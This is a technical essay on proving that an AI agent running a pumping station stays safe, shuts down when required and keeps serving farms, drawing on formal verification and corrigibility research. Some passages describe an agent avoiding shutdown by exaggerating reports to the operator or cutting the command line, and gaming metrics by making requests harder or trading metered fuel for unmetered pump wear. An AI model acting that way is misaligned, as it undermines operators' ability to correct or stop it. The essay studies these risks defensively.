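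*DDUO* (2021), which describes a tool for tracking privacy loss while a program runs, explains that when losses simply add up, it makes no difference if they are chosen along the way. Under advanced composition, a filter has to count slightly more loss than the original formula does. An odometer sometimes has to count even more, which Rogers and colleagues proved is unavoidable. A guard that used the original formula with losses the agent chose along the way could therefore approve too many analyses, even if its arithmetic were correct.

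### Showing the agent its remaining budget

The guard needs to know the remaining budget, and the agent can plan better if it knows it too. In reinforcement learning, *Saute RL* (2022) added the remaining safety budget to the state the agent observes, since the best action can depend on how much is left. The aim was to stay within the budget with probability one instead of only on average. Varying the starting budget during training made it possible to train one agent for many different budgets.

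The method did not prevent violations during training. A follow-up, *Effects of Safety State Augmentation on Safe Exploration* (2022), adjusted the starting budget during training to reduce them. An agent that keeps learning while it runs the station would still need a guard.

Ye and Tan tell LLM agents their remaining budget in the prompt. On 70 programming problems, agents with this information and firm limits used an average of 3,461 tokens, compared with 34,606 for agents with neither. The limited agents also had at most three rounds of revision instead of six, so the information alone may not explain the lower token use. They solved 52.9 per cent of the problems, compared with 60 per cent for the other agents. The difference was not statistically significant, but 70 problems are too few to rule out a real loss. Ye and Tan note that language models often exceed a tight budget stated in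 a prompt, so they use a separate monitor to halt the agent.

### Costs outside the ledger

A ledger can balance and still be wrong. In their work on delegated budgets, Zhu and Wang give the example of a receipt that records zero use for an action that used one unit. The six parts still add up to the amount issued. Zhu and Wang warn that if the agent's own reports are the only source of entries, the equation guarantees only that the ledger is consistent. The station's guard should therefore read a fuel gauge that the agent can't alter.

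The station's fuel ledger has no entries for pump wear, noise, or the time the operator spends approving requests. A tight budget can increase all three, because the agent can save a metered resource by using an unmetered one. For example, it might skip the daily filter cleaning to save fuel, which could wear out the pump.

The operator can meter the substitute as well, or forbid it. At the station, the operator could let the pump run only if the agent has cleaned the filters in the last 24 hours, which would require just one more timer. For a harm that might not happen, such as a flood, the operator would need a budget of expected harm, and its entries would be estimates instead of meter readings.

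## Eventual shutdown

A fuel reserve ensures that the station can shut down, but not that it will. A requirement that an agent stop may mean any of five things, and each needs its own kind of proof.

| Requirement | Class | What proves it |
|---|---|---|
| Off one day | liveness | a ranking function |
| Off by the end of year ten | safety, if time keeps passing | an invariant with a clock |
| Off within 90 minutes of a command | safety, if time keeps passing | an invariant with a countdown |
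| Shutdown always still possible | not a requirement on single runs | an invariant on the states from which someone can force a shutdown |
| Once off, stays off | safety | an invariant with one bit of memory |

"Once off, stays off" is the easiest shutdown requirement to state as an inductive invariant. Let h be true if the station has ever completed a shutdown. The invariant is "if h is true, the station is off", and a guard maintains it by blocking every start while h is true. Some starts may bypass the guard, such as when an engineer presses a manual switch or a motor restarts by itself after a power cut. Removing the pump's fuse at the end of the shutdown takes most of these starts out of the world model.

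### Proving that the station stops one day

The requirement that a system eventually shuts down is a pure liveness property, so proving it requires a ranking function, a measure that decreases with each step and cannot decrease forever. Its values can be whole numbers from 0 upwards, but not arbitrary fractions, because those could decrease forever, as in 1, 1/2, 1/4 and so on.

Suppose a fault can restart the 60-minute shutdown sequence, but at most n more times. Let k be the number of shutdown minutes still to run. The number of minutes left is no longer a ranking function, since a fault can raise it from 1 to 60. But this one works:

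R = k + 60n.

- A normal minute of shutdown reduces k by 1, so R falls by 1.
- A fault sets k to 60 and reduces n by 1, so R becomes 60 + 60(n − 1) = 60n. Before the fault, k was at least 1, so R was at least 60n + 1.

With three possible faults, R starts at 240, so the sequence takes at most 240 steps. The fuel reserve for a shutdown with restarts, f ≥ 0.5k + 30n, is the same as f ≥ 0.5R, so the station needs at least half a litre for each unit of R.

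This proof assumes that the steps happen, but a shutdown could halt at k = 17 and stay there. To exclude this, the world model needs a *fairness* assumption. *An Old-Fashioned Recipe for Real Time* (Abadi and Lamport, 1992) uses the weak version, in which an action that remains possible forever must happen infinitely often. For the station, this means that the next minute of the sequence eventually happens if nothing prevents it. Fairness is itself a liveness property, so no guard can enforce it by blocking actions, and the machinery has to provide it.

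The ranking function R also covers only a shutdown that has begun. Before that, the agent could serve the farms forever, so some other measure has to fall during ordinary service. Fuel would work if every minute used at least 0.001 litres and nobody refilled the tank. The 5,970 litres above the reserve would then last at most 5.97 million minutes, or about 11.4 years, after which the guard would start the shutdown. But the station's specification gives only a maximum rate of use, so some minutes could use no fuel and the level might never fall. The time left before a fixed date is a more reliable measure.

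### Turning a date into an invariant

Let t count the minutes from the start until the station is off. The station must be off when t reaches 5,259,600, the end of year ten. This requirement is not inductive, because it holds at t = 5,259,599 with the station in full operation and fails a minute later.

Working backwards as with fuel, we find that at least k minutes must remain before the date, where k is 60 during operation and 0 once the station is off:

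t + k ≤ 5,259,600.

At the start, t + k is 60. Two kinds of step can change t or k:

- **A minute of operation** raises t by 1 and leaves k at 60. The guard allows it only if t + 1 + 60 is at most 5,259,600, so the condition holds afterwards.
- **A minute of shutdown** raises t by 1 and lowers k by 1. The sum stays the same.

Once the station is off, neither number changes. The agent can always keep the condition true by starting the shutdown, and the guard must start it at t = 5,259,540 if the agent has not. If up to n faults can restart the sequence, the condition becomes t + R ≤ 5,259,600. With n = 3, the shutdown must begin three hours earlier. Any ranking function that falls by at least 1 per minute can turn a deadline into an invariant this way.

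A command works similarly, except that the countdown to its deadline starts when it arrives. Suppose the operator wants the station off within 90 minutes. When a command arrives, the guard sets a countdown d to 90 and reduces it by 1 each minute until the station is off. The invariant is that k ≤ d while a command is outstanding. A minute of shutdown reduces both numbers, and the guard allows another minute of operation only if d will still be at least 60 afterwards. The agent therefore has up to 30 minutes to finish what it is doing.

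If the operator had asked for 45 minutes, the proof would fail at the step where the command arrives, since k is 60 and d is 45. No guard could fix this, because the operator causes that step and a guard can't block it. The operator would have to accept a longer limit or install a faster shutdown.

The countdown also needs a rule for repeated or interrupted commands. Abadi and Lamport define two kinds of timer. A *volatile* timer requires an action once it has been possible for a given time without interruption. A *persistent* timer adds up all the time during which the action was possible. If a loose wire drops the command signal for one minute in every hour, a volatile 90-minute timer never runs out. An operator who presses the button every 20 minutes also prevents the countdown from finishing if each press sets d back to 90. The guard should record the first command and start the countdown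 only once.

### Clocks that stop

Even a correct proof of this kind does not guarantee shutdown if the clock stops. Suppose it stops at t = 100 while the station is operating. Then t + k stays at 160 and the invariant holds forever, but the pump may also run forever.

*Sooner Is Safer Than Later* (Henzinger, 1992) explains that "something good will happen eventually" is a standard liveness property, but "something good will happen soon" has many characteristics of safety because time keeps moving. Henzinger's earlier dissertation, *The Temporal Specification and Verification of Real-Time Systems* (1991), shows how the classification of a bounded-response property depends on what the model assumes about time.

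| Assumption about recorded times | Class of "a response within 90 minutes" |
|---|---|
| They can be in any order | liveness |
| They never go backwards, but may stand still | neither |
| They never go backwards, and they increase without limit | safety |

If timestamps can be in any order, a missing response can still appear later in the log with an earlier timestamp, so no log proves a violation. If time can't go backwards, a log that jumps from minute 0 to minute 91 without a response proves one. But time might stand still at minute 0 while the agent takes step after step. Each finite part of that run could still be followed by a timely response, so no log proves a violation. Every violation shows in a log only when time has to advance. This question didn't arise in the earlier classification of "shut down by year ten" as a safety property because that classification counted steps instead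 of minutes.

Henzinger concludes that people can write a deadline in the form they find natural, as something that must happen, and then prove it with the simpler methods used for safety properties.

Abadi and Lamport treat time as an ordinary variable, *now*, which never decreases. To express a deadline, they require that *now* not pass it before the action occurs. Their specifications allow behaviours in which time stops, so a deadline can be met by stopping time. They call this "an apparent absurdity", which disappears if one reads the formula as a description of what happens and not as a program that controls time. To exclude stopped time, they add the liveness condition that *now* eventually exceeds every number. This also excludes clocks that keep slowing down, advancing by half a minute, then a quarter, then an eighth, and so on, without ever reaching one minute. They name such behaviours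 after Zeno's paradox.

But adding this condition can hide a mistake. A model of the station that includes the impossible 45-minute promise gets stuck when a command arrives, because time can't pass minute 45 until the shutdown finishes, and the shutdown can't finish until minute 60. If we require time to continue, the only runs left are those in which nobody sends a command, and the promise holds in all of them. Abadi and Lamport found the same problem in a message queue whose longest permitted delay was shorter than its shortest. They therefore check instead that every finite behaviour the model allows can continue with time increasing without limit. If any of them can't, the timing rules contradict each other and the specification has to change.

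At the real station, the computer might freeze with the pump on. The farms' water would keep flowing while t, k and every other number in the computer stayed fixed. A common remedy is a watchdog, a separate timer that cuts power to the pump unless the computer resets it every few minutes. The proof then depends on the watchdog's clock instead of the computer's. This assumes less, because the watchdog does only one thing and an engineer can test it by unplugging the computer. The program should reset the watchdog only after raising t. Otherwise, if t stopped increasing while the rest of the program kept running, the watchdog might not cut the power.

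### When "one day" already contains a deadline

In many models, a proof that every run eventually reaches a shutdown also proves that a fixed deadline exists, meaning a number N such that every run reaches a shutdown within N steps. This holds whenever there are finitely many starting states and each state has finitely many possible next states.

If there were no such N, some runs would take more than 10 steps to shut down, some more than 1,000, and so on without limit. Since there are finitely many starting states, at least one of them would begin runs with arbitrarily long delays. That state has finitely many next states, so at least one of these would also allow arbitrarily long delays. Repeating the argument from there produces an endless run that never shuts down, which contradicts the assumption that every run does. This form of compactness argument is known as König's lemma.

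If there are finitely many states, N is at most the number of states in which the station is still on. A longer run would visit one of them twice, and another run could repeat that loop forever without shutting down. But N can be too large to be useful. The aquifer's deficit alone has 10,000,001 possible values, so even a small model of the station could allow a delay of 19 years. The operator still has to choose an acceptable date and prove that the station will shut down by then.

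The argument fails when there is no limit on how long the surroundings can delay shutdown. Suppose the last valve needs a repair crew, and the world model assumes only that the crew comes eventually (a fairness assumption). Each day, the crew either comes or doesn't. Every permitted run reaches a shutdown, but the delay could be a day, a year or a century. The argument above would construct the run in which the crew never comes, but the fairness assumption excludes that run, so the possible steps alone no longer determine which runs can occur.

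It also fails when one state has infinitely many next states. Suppose the water authority answers a shutdown notice by setting a notice period of any whole number of days. Every run ends because each notice period is finite, but no fixed number of days is long enough for all of them. A ranking function for this system can't use whole numbers alone, because its value before the authority answers would have to exceed every possible notice period. The function can instead assign that state the value ω, which is greater than every whole number. The first step down from ω reaches a whole number, and from there the value can fall only finitely many times.

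Assuming that the crew will eventually come is too weak for a station that has to stop within ten years, because the crew could arrive after that. The operator needs either a contract that sets a maximum delay for the crew's arrival or a way to finish the shutdown without the crew.

### Keeping shutdown possible

"A shutdown is always still possible" is a requirement on branching futures, which branching-time logic can express directly. Linear-time logic describes single runs, and *Proving Possibility Properties* (Lamport, 1995) notes that no linear-time formula means "always possibly P" for every system. Lamport shows that one can still prove the property for a particular system with the ordinary methods.

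In Lamport's example, two numbers x and y start at 0. Each step changes x by 1 in either direction or, if x is 0, changes y by 1 in either direction. Many runs never reach y = 17, but it is always possible to get there. To prove this, he restricts the later steps so that, from any state, x moves towards 0 and then y moves towards 17. He shows that y keeps reaching 17 in the restricted system, and that every finite history of the original system can continue under the restriction.

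A guarantee that shutdown is possible is weak, because success may still depend on luck. With 20 litres of fuel, the station can complete a shutdown if the sequence averages 0.3 litres a minute, but at the highest rate the fuel would run out after 40 minutes. The operator needs to know that the shutdown will succeed whatever happens around the station.

We can calculate the states that offer this assurance:

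1. Let F₀ be the states in which the station is off.
2. Let F₁ contain F₀ and every state from which some available action leads to F₀ whatever the surroundings do.
3. Let F₂ contain F₁ and every state from which some available action leads to F₁ whatever the surroundings do, and continue in this way.

Let F be the set of all states in this list. From any state in F, the agent can force a shutdown within a known number of steps. For fuel alone, F is the set of states with f ≥ 0.5k. If the valve can jam or the power can fail, F shrinks to the states from which the agent can still force a shutdown despite those events.

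"The state is in F" is an ordinary condition on states, and it is a controlled invariant if the station can stay off. From each state in F, the action that brings the shutdown closer leads to a state in F. A guard can therefore allow any other action whose possible outcomes are all in F. The station may still run for years inside F, since the guard only keeps the shutdown achievable.

F also depends on who can force the shutdown. If the agent holds the only password to the shutdown program, the agent can stop the station but the operator can't. If the agent might resist, the operator should treat its choices as part of the surroundings and include in F only the states from which the guard and the operator can finish a shutdown whatever the agent does. This makes F smaller.

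Lamport doubts that possibility properties reveal much about a real system and recommends them mainly as a check on the model, in particular to prove that it allows events the system can't prevent. For example, a user can always press a key, so a model in which the user sometimes can't is wrong. The same check is useful for the station. If the model has a state in which a shutdown command can't occur, every guarantee about shutdown commands holds vacuously in that state.

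### Influence over the command

The countdown invariant covers what happens after a shutdown command, but it doesn't limit how the agent influences the operator's decision to send one. Suppose that in year six the operator considers closing the station, then decides against it because the agent sends a report that exaggerates the damage to crops. No command appears in the log, so the countdown never starts and the invariant holds. In another run with the same log, the operator might never have considered closing the station. The two runs differ in what the operator would have done without the report.

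A guard can at least block particular kinds of interference by the agent, such as disconnecting the command line, deleting messages or changing the operator's password. The operator can also make shutdown the default. Under a *lease*, the station may run for only 30 days unless the operator renews its permission. Let e be the number of minutes left on the lease. The invariant is k ≤ e, and the guard starts the shutdown when e falls to 60. An agent that cuts off all communication then causes its own shutdown. The operator has to renew the lease about 121 times in ten years, each time with a signature that the agent can't forge.

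Under a lease, the agent can still use persuasion, since it can argue for a renewal as easily as against a closure. A lease also creates a new risk, because the farms lose their water if someone forgets to renew it.

### Agents that have no reason to resist

Another approach is to design an agent that doesn't want to influence the command. *Corrigibility* (Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues, 2015) lists five criteria for such an agent. A guard could enforce a version of each of four of them, but each version leaves out part of the original criterion.

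| Criterion | Version that a log could refute | What this version misses |
|---|---|---|
| The agent shuts down when asked | off within 90 minutes of a command | influence over whether anyone asks |
| It has no incentive to prevent the request | it never blocks or alters the command line | persuading the operator |
| It has no incentive to cause the request | it never sends the command itself | working badly so that the operator sends it |
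| Any agents it creates also obey | it starts no program outside the guard | programs that other people write on its advice |
| Otherwise it pursues its normal goal as well as it can | none | everything, since this compares the agent with others it might have been |

Incentives matter even if a guard controls the agent's actions, because the guard covers only the ways of avoiding shutdown that are in the world model. An agent that gains from avoiding shutdown has a reason to look for others, and over ten years it has a lot of time to do so.

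Soares and colleagues examined Stuart Armstrong's proposal of *utility indifference*, which gives the agent a bonus at shutdown equal to the value it loses by stopping, so that it gains nothing by preventing or causing the shutdown command. But such an agent also gains nothing from a working switch, so it has no reason to repair a broken one or to give one to the agents it creates. Soares and colleagues concluded that none of the proposals they examined met all the criteria.

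In *Corrigibility with Utility Preservation*, Holtman (2019) designed a safety layer that counteracts an agent's incentive to resist changes. Unlike the indifferent agent, agents with this layer acquire an incentive to protect key parts of it. Holtman proved that the layer works in a large set of "non-hostile universes", but warned that forces in a hostile universe may be strong enough to break it.

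In *The Shutdown Problem*, Elliott Thornley (2024) proved that agents whose preferences satisfy some innocent-looking conditions will often try to prevent or cause the pressing of a shutdown button, even if they have to give up something they value. More patient agents will sacrifice more. This is a problem for an agent managing an aquifer over ten years, because it needs patience to do the job well.

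Thornley proposes training agents that have no preference between runs of different lengths but still prefer better results among runs of the same length. Such an agent should be unwilling to give anything up to delay its shutdown. *Towards Shutdownable Agents via Stochastic Choice* (Thornley, Roman and colleagues, 2024) tests part of the idea on simple agents that move around small grids. An agent's reward shrinks when it keeps choosing the same run length. The agents learned to vary the length at random and to collect rewards effectively within each length. Running a pumping station is much more complex than moving around these grids. A preference also can't serve as an invariant of the station, because one run shows what the agent chose but not how often it would have chosen otherwise.

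### Nayebi's proofs and their limits

*Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (Nayebi, 2025) scores an agent on five things: deference to the human, keeping the off switch usable, truthfulness, low impact and success at its task. The weights make the first four outweigh any gain on the task. Nayebi proves that in a one-round game, the best policy is always to propose an action and wait for a person to approve it. For the station, this would mean up to 5,259,600 approvals, so the agent would not be unattended.

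Another theorem covers many rounds and allows for errors in learning and planning. However, its conditions are very restrictive. Let γ be the discount factor, which is how much the agent values a reward in the next round compared with the same reward now. Let S be the largest possible total score in a round, which is at least the sum of the four safety weights. The theorem requires a certain safety margin to exceed 2Sγ/(1 − γ). That margin can't be larger than the smallest of the four safety weights, so it is less than S/4. Therefore

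2γ/(1 − γ) < 1/4, which gives γ < 1/9.

This holds for any choice of weights. If each round took a minute, a reward ten minutes away would count for less than one three-billionth of an immediate reward, so an agent with that discount factor could not plan an irrigation season.

The theorem's bound on the chance of failure also contains the factor 1 + 1/γ + 1/γ² + …, with one term for each round. With γ below 1/9, this factor exceeds 435 million after ten rounds. As with discounted harms, the cause is that a late failure hardly affects the discounted total, so a planner that is nearly optimal overall may still fail badly later. A further bound, on the gradual loss of human control, is no better than 0.9999999 over 5,259,600 rounds. These results might suit a short exchange with a chatbot, but they give no assurance of safety over a decade.

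Nayebi also proves that no program can decide, for every agent and every environment, whether the agent will ever violate corrigibility. The proof uses an agent that runs a program P and violates corrigibility if and only if P finishes. A program that could decide whether this agent ever violates corrigibility could also decide whether P finishes, and Alan Turing showed that no program can do that for every P.

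The proof is sound, but it concerns a method that has to work for *all* agents, so it doesn't rule out proving that one particular system is safe. Nayebi lists restricting the class of agents as one way around the result, but thinks people are unlikely to accept it. Adding a guard is a similar way around it that doesn't restrict the agent's program, because the proof then has to cover only the guard and the world model.

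Nayebi claims that, for a limited number of steps, a randomised test can efficiently decide whether the chance of a violation is exactly zero. Taken literally, this is almost certainly too strong. Suppose an agent picks some random bits, checks whether they solve a hard puzzle, and misbehaves only if they do. Its chance of misbehaving is zero exactly when the puzzle has no solution. A fast test could therefore decide whether a solution exists for any puzzle whose solutions are quick to check. These problems make up the class NP, and most computer scientists believe that no fast method can decide all of them.

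Repeated trials can distinguish an agent that never misbehaves from one that does so with at least some fixed probability. For example, an agent that misbehaves in at least one run in 1,000 has less than a 5 per cent chance of passing 3,000 independent trials. But trials only test behaviour up to their final step, so an agent that first misbehaves one step later passes every time. An inductive invariant holds at every step, however long the run.

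### Disposing of satellites

Satellite operators already work with a shutdown deadline and a reserve. In 2022, the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which licenses satellites in the United States, adopted a rule requiring satellites that end their missions in low Earth orbit to leave it within five years, down from a guideline of 25. The rule is a safety property because a satellite still in that orbit five years and a day after its mission ends is proof of a violation.

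The invariant has the same form as the station's. At every moment of the mission, the satellite must have enough propellant for the disposal manoeuvre and enough time to complete it. Its operator has to stop normal work while both remain. But the deadline is counted from the end of the mission, so extending the mission also postpones the deadline. A fixed date for leaving orbit also requires a limit on the mission's length.

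Some satellites can deorbit without propellant. In a low enough orbit, the thin upper atmosphere slows a satellite until it falls and burns up. Its altitude acts as a ranking function that keeps decreasing even if every system on board has failed. This is the safest kind of shutdown, since it needs neither a working agent nor a command. The descent time depends on solar activity, which changes the density of the upper atmosphere, so the operator should plan for the slowest descent.

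Disposal from higher orbits depends on the propellant reserve. Dish Network had agreed to move its EchoStar-7 satellite about 300 kilometres above its working orbit at the end of its mission. The satellite was geostationary, far above the orbits that the five-year rule covers, but its disposal also needed propellant. Dish planned the date of the move from an estimate of the remaining propellant, and in early 2022, a few months before that date, it found that very little was left. The satellite reached only about 122 kilometres above its working orbit, and in 2023 Dish agreed to pay a $150,000 penalty in what the FCC described as its first enforcement action over space debris. A reserve is sufficient only if it covers the largest error in the propellant estimate as well as the disposal itself.

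## Continued usefulness

An agent that never starts the pump meets the first four of the station's six requirements. The pump never runs against a closed valve, the aquifer has no deficit, there is plenty of fuel for a shutdown, and the agent can carry out a shutdown order at any time. Only the fifth requirement, to keep serving the farms, rules this agent out.

Each prohibition reduces what an agent may do, but for most equipment, adding prohibitions will never rule out an agent that does nothing, so the operator has to require usefulness separately. A mine pump is an exception. The mine floods if nobody runs the pump, so an agent in charge of it can break a safety rule by doing nothing.

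Training can produce agents that are nearly as idle. *Adaptive GR(1)-Specification Repair for Liveness-Preserving Shielding in Reinforcement Learning* (Georgescu, Goodall and colleagues, 2025) reports results for agents trained on Seaquest, an Atari game in which a submarine rescues divers and must not run out of oxygen. Two standard methods for safe reinforcement learning produced agents that never ran out of oxygen but scored only about 20 points in training. An agent with a shield was just as safe and scored about 225.

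### Four readings of "useful"

"Keep on serving the irrigation requests" could mean at least four things. In each case, the duty ends when the operator orders a shutdown.

| Reading | Class | A poor agent that satisfies it |
|---|---|---|
| Service happens again and again, forever | liveness | serves on days 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on, which is 12 times in ten years |
| Every request is eventually met | liveness | meets a request from year one in year nine |
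| Every request is met within a day | safety, if time keeps passing | takes 23 hours over every request, even in a heatwave |
| The ability to serve is never lost | controlled invariant, if the agent can preserve it | never pumps and keeps the tank full |

Neither of the two liveness readings implies the other. A station that waters one farm every day and ignores the rest serves again and again but leaves requests unmet. If the farmers stop asking, a station can meet every request without ever serving again.

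An unfair queue can also leave someone waiting forever while the service stays busy. *Reducing Liveness to Safety in First-Order Logic* (Padon, Hoenicke and colleagues, 2018) gives the example of a bug that puts each new arrival at the front of the queue. If arrivals keep coming, somebody further back never gets a turn.

The readings that mention requests also give the agent a reason to reduce the number of requests, for example by making the request form harder to use. The log should therefore record a request when the farm sends it, not when the agent accepts it, and should mark it as met only when the farm has received the full amount of water. A rule about average quality would not be a substitute, because no one can use a log to refute a claim about a long-run average.

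### A timer for the daily deadline

A daily deadline is probably the closest of the four readings to what the farms want. It is a bounded response, like the 90-minute shutdown, but several requests can be waiting at once, so the proof needs an assumption about how many arrive.

Suppose the requests that arrive in any 24 hours need at most 600 minutes of pumping in total. At 120 litres a minute this comes to 72,000 litres, exactly what the aquifer regains in a day. The station serves the oldest request first. For each waiting request, let a be its age in minutes, and let w be the minutes of pumping needed to finish it and everything ahead of it. The invariant is that every waiting request satisfies

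a + w ≤ 1,440.

No request is waiting at the start, so the invariant holds. Three kinds of step matter after that.

- **A request arrives.** Its age is 0. Every other waiting request has an age below 1,440, because its w is at least 1, so all of them arrived within the last 24 hours. By the assumption, the whole queue needs at most 600 minutes, and so w is at most 600. The new request joins the back of the queue and doesn't delay the others.
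- **The station pumps for a minute.** Each a rises by 1 and each w falls by 1, so the sums stay the same.
- **The station waits for a minute.** Each a rises by 1. The guard allows this only if the oldest request is at most 839 minutes old. Afterwards no a exceeds 840 and no w exceeds 600, so no sum exceeds 1,440.

The guard therefore needs to check only one timer, the age of the oldest request. When that age reaches 840 minutes (14 hours), the guard has to start the pump if the agent hasn't. If the pump can break down, the guard has to start it earlier to leave time for repairs.

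The guard can't make the assumption about arrivals true, because the farms decide when to request pumping. If they requested 25 hours of it every day, no schedule could keep up. The station could refuse the excess, but a fixed formula should decide which requests it refuses. For example, it could refuse any request that would bring the last 24 hours' total above 600 minutes. An agent that could choose which requests to refuse could refuse them all and never miss a deadline.

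### Proving service without a deadline

Sometimes nobody can name a deadline. The pump may have to wait for gas to clear, for example, when the world model assumes only that the gas clears eventually. The requirement is then a liveness property, and the usual proof uses a ranking function. For models with finitely many states, *Liveness Checking as Safety Checking* (Biere, Artho and Schuppan, 2002) gives another method, which turns the liveness property into an invariant.

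Suppose the agent inspects the valve, reads the fuel gauge, files a report, waits, and inspects the valve again. If the state is the same as at the first inspection, the agent could repeat this loop forever without serving anyone. As with the bound on shutdown delays, a run in a finite model that stops serving for good must eventually repeat a state, creating such a loop. The station therefore serves infinitely often in every run exactly when no reachable state can recur without service in between.

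This is a fact about two moments, whereas an invariant has to be about one. The solution is to add two pieces of auxiliary state:

1. A *saved copy*, which is empty at first. At any one moment it may record the present state, and after that it never changes.
2. A flag, which becomes true if the station serves at or after that moment.

The requirement becomes "if the present state equals the saved copy, the flag is true". Nobody knows which state will recur, so the model allows the copy to be saved at any moment, and the proof has to cover every choice. The saved copy and the flag don't affect what the station can do. For an event that has to happen only once, such as the first delivery, the flag records whether it has happened since the start of the run, rather than since the copy was saved. A station that has shut down repeats its last state forever, so an ordered shutdown should also count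 as success.

The new condition may still need strengthening. Suppose a countdown falls by 1 every minute until the station serves. The extra condition is "if the station hasn't served since the copy, the countdown is lower than in the copy". Each minute preserves it, and it implies that the present state differs from the copy. The countdown is a ranking function, so the method still needs one here. The method's advantage is that a tool built to find invariants can search for the proof.

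This method requires a larger model. If a state takes n bits, the state and its copy take 2n + 1, where the extra bit shows whether the copy is still empty. The flag and each fairness assumption add one bit each. A model of the station with 24 bits for the deficit, 11 for a timer and 3 for the valve, pump and queue would grow from 38 bits to 78. The number of states roughly squares, from N to at most 2N(N + 1).

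Biere and colleagues tried the method on part of FireWire, a standard for connecting computers and cameras, whose connected devices must elect a leader. If two devices compete, each chooses a short or a long wait at random, and the proof assumes that they eventually choose differently. On seven correct versions of the model, the saved-copy method took between 3.5 and 6 times as long as an ordinary liveness check. The slowest took 26 minutes instead of 7.5. On versions with a deliberate bug, it took 1.6 to 3.1 times as long and always found the shortest run that showed the fault. More recently, Xia, Cimatti and colleagues, in *Avoiding the Shoals*, replaced the single large check with a sequence of smaller safety checks.

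The method fails if the state can grow without limit. Suppose the state includes a log that gains a line every minute. No state ever recurs, so the saved-copy condition holds even if the station never serves anyone. This failure is dangerous because a useless agent passes the check. Leaving the log out of the model solves the problem if the log never affects what the station does.

Some unbounded quantities do affect the method, such as the numbers in a take-a-number queue. Padon and colleagues use such a queue as their main example. The next number to be issued and the number being served both rise forever, so the full state may never recur. They therefore compare only the part of the state that concerns a finite set of objects, chosen separately for each run. For one farm's request, the set could be the farm and the finitely many customers ahead of it. That part of the state can take only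 finitely many forms, so it must recur if the request waits forever. The recurrence counts as a failure only if everyone in the set has had the turns that the fairness assumptions promise.

With this repair, they produced what they believe to be the first machine-checked liveness proof of Stoppable Paxos, a protocol that lets a group of computers agree on a sequence of commands and then stop. The repaired check never passes a system that fails, but it can reject one that works. Lotan, Elad and colleagues (2026) return to ranking functions for such systems and combine them with prophecy variables that predict how many steps remain until an event.

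### Keeping the ability to serve

Robotics researchers have worked on the remaining reading, preserved ability, because a robot can't work for months on one battery charge. *Robot ecology* (Egerstedt, Pauli and colleagues, 2018) proposed treating survival as a constraint on everything a robot does, by analogy with animals, whose surroundings limit what they can do. Rare events become likely over a long deployment, so the robot needs stronger guarantees than it would for an afternoon's demonstration.

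Notomista and Egerstedt, in *Persistification of Robotic Tasks*, gave a method for making a task last longer than the battery. A robot must never let its charge run out, which means keeping enough to reach a charger from wherever it is. At each moment a controller takes the command û that the task calls for and chooses the permitted command u that differs from it least:

minimise ‖u − û‖², subject to keeping the energy condition true.

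This guard corrects actions instead of just blocking them. It has been applied to exploring and monitoring an area, both in simulation and with a team of wheeled robots.

The energy condition keeps the robot able to work, but the task command û determines whether it does. If û is "stay where you are", a robot on its charger satisfies the condition forever without working. A requirement to preserve the robot's ability to work therefore supplements the daily deadline but does not replace it.

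The pumping station can't recharge, so it has to ration its fuel. The earlier reserve of 30 litres guarantees only a proper shutdown, and a station that runs without a break uses up the rest in 5.7 years. Suppose instead that the station burns fuel only while pumping, and that the operator wants it to be able to pump for 600 minutes on every remaining day. One day's service takes at most 600 × 0.002 = 1.2 litres. With m days left and f litres in the tank, the condition is

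f ≥ 30 + 1.2m.

At the start m is 3,653, with the last half-day counted as a full day, so the station needs 4,413.6 litres and has 6,000. A day of service lowers f by at most 1.2 and m by 1, which preserves the condition. The guard allows extra pumping only from the surplus, which is about 1,586 litres at the start. The farms can therefore have water for all ten years.

The aquifer needs a similar condition. Pumping at the full rate for 600 minutes adds 42,000 litres to the deficit, and the aquifer recovers the same amount over the other 840 minutes of the day. The guard should therefore keep 42,000 litres of the permitted deficit unused at the start of each day.

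### Shields that make an agent act

Most shields for learned agents only prevent harm. In *Follow the STARs*, Anand, Nayak and colleagues (2025) built one that also makes the agent do its job. It works with any agent that assigns a probability to each possible action, and it adjusts those probabilities at every step.

The shield needs a map of which states can follow which, but not the probability of each transition. From the map and the requirement, a program computes which actions the agent must never take, which it must eventually stop taking, and which it must keep returning to. The shield sets the probability of forbidden actions to zero. For each action that the agent must keep returning to, it counts how many times the agent could have taken the action but didn't. It adds γ times this count to the action's probability, where γ is a setting the operator can change at any time. It then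 rescales the probabilities to add up to 1, removes any action whose probability is at or below a threshold θ, and rescales again.

For example, suppose the agent pumps with probability 1 per cent and waits with probability 99 per cent, with γ = 0.1 and θ = 0.05. After c missed opportunities, the probability of waiting is 0.99/(1 + 0.1c). This falls to just under 50 per cent after 10 missed opportunities and to 5 per cent after 188. The shield then removes the option to wait, so the agent has to pump. With one opportunity a minute, the agent reaches this point in a little over three hours.

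Anand and colleagues prove a general limit on the count, for shields that only encourage actions:

c ≤ max(1, (1/θ − 1)/γ),

which is 190 in this example. The shield therefore enforces a liveness requirement by enforcing a stricter safety property, and "c is at most 190" is an inductive invariant. Actions that must eventually stop work the same way. Each use lowers the probability of the action by γ, so with γ at 0.1 the agent can take it at most ten times in any one state.

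This limit is more useful than the liveness requirement itself. The researchers point out that if an agent can get from any state to any other and gives every action a nonzero chance, it will return to the target infinitely often with probability 1, even without a shield. But those visits may be extremely rare, and the shield lets the operator control how often they happen.

The main test used 383 small grids, each with a robot trained to collect rewards. The shield had to bring the robot back to a target area repeatedly. Over 100,000 steps per grid, shielded robots visited the target much more often than robots that moved more randomly, while earning a similar reward. Raising γ brought more visits and less reward, especially when the target was far from the rewards. At one decision a minute, 100,000 steps would cover only 69 days of the station's run. In a second test, the researchers trained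 a simulated lunar lander to touch down safely anywhere and used the shield to direct it to the landing pad. They published recordings of this test but no success rate. The group's project page at MPI-SWS, *Liveness Shielding of AI Systems*, describes newer work on turning written procedure manuals into compliance checks for LLM agents.

### When a repair gives up the service

Georgescu and colleagues studied what a shield should do when its world model turns out to be wrong. Their specifications have the form "if the surroundings satisfy these assumptions, the system satisfies these guarantees", and both the assumptions and the guarantees can include things that must happen again and again. A program uses the specification to compute the states from which the system can still meet every guarantee, and the shield blocks any action that leaves this set. The shield therefore keeps the agent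 able to do what the guarantees require it to do repeatedly, but as the researchers note, it doesn't force the agent to do it.

When the environment violates an assumption, the program weakens that assumption until it fits what happened. If the guarantees can still be met, the program computes a new shield. Otherwise it weakens the guarantees as well, trying small changes before large ones.

The test case was a mine pump that has to run after high water and stay off after a methane reading, because pumping near methane could cause an explosion. The original specification assumed that high water and methane never occur together. In the test they did, so the two rules conflicted. The repaired rule requires pumping only when there is high water and no methane. Rewards are negative because they count penalties, so a value closer to zero is better.

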